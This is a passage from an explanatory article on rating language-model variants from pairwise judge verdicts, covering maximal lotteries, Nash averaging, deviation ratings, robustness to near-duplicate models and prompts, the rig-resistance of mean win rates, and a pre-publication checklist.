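Repeated scoring can also break ties. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. The judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time, up from 48.4%, at five times the cost.

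None of these tests ranked whole models. A judge that often picks the wrong answer on individual prompts may still rank models correctly over hundreds of prompts, because some of its mistakes cancel out. So although the results undermine the assumption that pairwise verdicts are always more accurate, they don't show that absolute scores rank variants better than a round-robin does.

Whichever format evaluators choose, they should test the judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the variants' answers are. In the same study, including deliberately unhelpful answers raised the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling good answers apart. On pairs of good answers where neither the scores nor the labels tied, it agreed with the labels only 67.6% of the time.

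### Ratings that copies cannot change

An evaluator who wants to summarise a whole pool can use a rating that is unaffected by copies of a model. The rating is based on a two-player game in which each player picks a model without seeing the other's choice. If the first player picks model i and the second picks model j, the first player's payoff is p(i,j) − p(j,i), the margin by which the judge prefers i to j, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. Either player may choose at random, picking model i with probability x(i).

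A player wants probabilities that no choice by the opponent can beat on average:

sum over i of x(i) · [p(i,j) − p(j,i)] ≥ 0, for every model j.

Such probabilities, or weights, always exist, and a set of them is called a maximal lottery. If both players use one, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the running example, A beats B by 10 percentage points and C by 20. A player who always picks A cannot lose on average, but putting any weight on B or C gives an advantage to an opponent who picks A. A therefore gets all the weight, as would any model that beats every other, and adding ten copies of C doesn't change this.

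The AlphaGo programs and Zen form a cycle, so the weight must be spread among them. In a cycle of three, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Program | Margin between the other two | Weight | Round-robin win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, value network | 100 points | 62.5% | 55% |
| AlphaGo, policy network | 20 points | 12.5% | 65% |
| Zen | 40 points | 25% | 30% |

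To check the weights, suppose the opponent always picks the value version. It gains 40 points against the policy version, which it faces 12.5% of the time, and loses 20 points against Zen, which it faces 25% of the time. The expected gain and loss cancel out, as they do for the other two choices.

The policy version has the highest average but the smallest weight. Its average depends on beating Zen every time, and a player who picked it often would lose to an opponent who picked the value version. If the pool contained two copies of Zen, they would split Zen's 25% weight and the other weights would stay the same.

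Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns these weights into ratings. It rates each model by its average payoff against the weighted mixture of models, using the most evenly spread weights if several sets work. The original method uses log-odds as payoffs, but these are infinite when a model wins every comparison, as the policy version does against Zen, so the figures here use margins. In the running example, A's rating is 0, B's is −10 and C's is −20.

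### What copy-proof ratings do not fix

Every model with a positive weight has the same rating, so ties are common. All three Go programs have a rating of 0, although each pair has a clear winner.

A rating that ignores copies can still depend on which distinct models are in the pool. Suppose model E joins A and B, and beats A 80% of the time and B 60% of the time. All the weight then goes to E, so each model's rating is its win percentage minus its loss percentage against E. A's rating is −60 and B's is −20, which puts B ahead even though A still beats B directly.

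Lanctot and colleagues propose a method that avoids this reversal and gives a fuller ranking. It finds the maximal lottery, places the models with positive weight at the top, then repeats this with the remaining models. In this example, E comes first, then A, then B. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for AI agents, the method sorted 25 models into 17 levels, with GPT-4 alone at the top.

Small changes in the data can also shift all the weight from one variant to another. Suppose A beat B 50.5% of the time instead of 55%. A would still have all the weight, and C's rating would still be −20. But if A beat B 49.5% of the time, B would have all the weight and C's rating would be −60. With 500 prompts, chance alone could easily cause this one-point change. It would move A's and B's round-robin win rates by half a point each and leave C's unchanged.

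The mix of users can have a similar effect. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 and Spanish speakers prefer 3 to 1, with every preference split 80% to 20%. If English speakers make up 49% of users, models 1 and 3 each get about 49.5% of the weight. If they make up 51%, model 1 gets all of it.

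Their robust lotteries, the method described earlier for protecting the worst-served group, guard against this. The evaluator decides how far the mix may shift. On Arena votes, win rates on the votes used for fitting and on new votes differed by roughly 6 percentage points when the evaluator allowed no shift, and by about 2 points when the evaluator allowed any mix.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding a variant cannot change the weights of unrelated models if the variant does no better than an existing model against any opponent. This guarantee is useful for pools of checkpoints, but it doesn't cover a checkpoint that is worse overall yet better against one opponent. Robust lotteries also produce a mixture of models rather than a ranking, which is less helpful to a developer who has to release a single variant.

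### When prompts are near-copies too

Near-duplicate prompts can bias an average just as near-duplicate models can. One version of Nash averaging addresses this by having one player pick an agent and the other pick the task on which that agent will do badly. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing agents with scores on 54 Atari games. Four agents tied for first, and only four games received any weight. When they added human scores and an agent that moved at random, a different group of four tied for first, and only one of the original four games kept any weight.

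*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extends copy-proof ratings to games with any number of players, such as one where two players pick models and a third picks the prompt. The method starts from a joint plan for all the players' choices and calculates how much a player would gain by ignoring the plan and always making one particular choice.

1. Find the plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible.
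2. Record that gain as the rating of every choice that reaches it.
3. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat the process for the remaining choices.

The resulting ratings are unique and never above zero. A model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In the running example, with margins as payoffs, the method gives the same ratings as before: 0, −10 and −20.

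Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when developers pursue a high rating. Each new simulated model had the combination of skills that would give it the top score. The models increasingly specialised in skills that the prompts over-represented when they were rated with Elo, but kept a broader range under a copy-proof rating.

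In their game, the prompt player earns more for prompts that separate the models. Those may not be the prompts that users send or the ones where harm would matter most. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes the decision about which prompts matter away from the evaluator. A developer who chose test prompts to resemble real use has good reason to weight them equally.

### The case for keeping mean win rates

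Mean win rates are simple, change gradually with the data and rank the whole pool. They are also hard to rig by training on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, by Gordienko and colleagues, found that mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. That result doesn't seem to depend on families of similar models, since the median number of tasks needed to rig the ranking on BIG-Bench Hard barely changed when the researchers kept only the best model from each developer account.

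The advantage is less clear among the strongest models, whose developers have the most to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place under mean win rate by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.98% under the plain mean and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

This resistance helps most when the test prompts are public. It doesn't protect against someone who adds opponents to the pool, so a report that gives a mean win rate should still include the head-to-head results.

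### Checks before publishing a trade-off plot

The first four of these steps use verdicts that the evaluator already has from a full round-robin.

1. **Print the full matrix for each axis.** Include the number of comparisons for each pair and the rule for ties.
2. **Merge near-copies.** These are models that tie on most prompts and have similar win rates against everyone else. Average their results and count the group as one opponent. This has to come before the next step, because if the pool contains C and a copy of it, leaving out either one still puts B ahead of A.
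3. **Recompute the scores with each opponent left out.** Without opponent k, model i's win rate becomes [(n − 1) · w(i) − p(i,k)] / (n − 2). In the running example, leaving out C puts A back in front of B. If the old and new variants swap places on either axis, report it beside the plot. Elo ratings need a new fit each time.
4. **Test the triples that contain both variants.** Check whether the winner of their direct comparison also does at least as well as the loser against each other model. A pool of seven has five such triples per axis. Resample whole prompts to allow for chance. A clear failure means that adding more models like the third one could reverse the order, even if leaving one out did not.
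5. **Confirm the improvement head-to-head on fresh prompts.** Compare the old and new variants on both axes, using prompts that played no part in choosing the new one. If the claim is "more helpful and no less harmless", state the largest acceptable loss of harmlessness beforehand. Report these two win rates, with their intervals, as the main evidence for the improvement.
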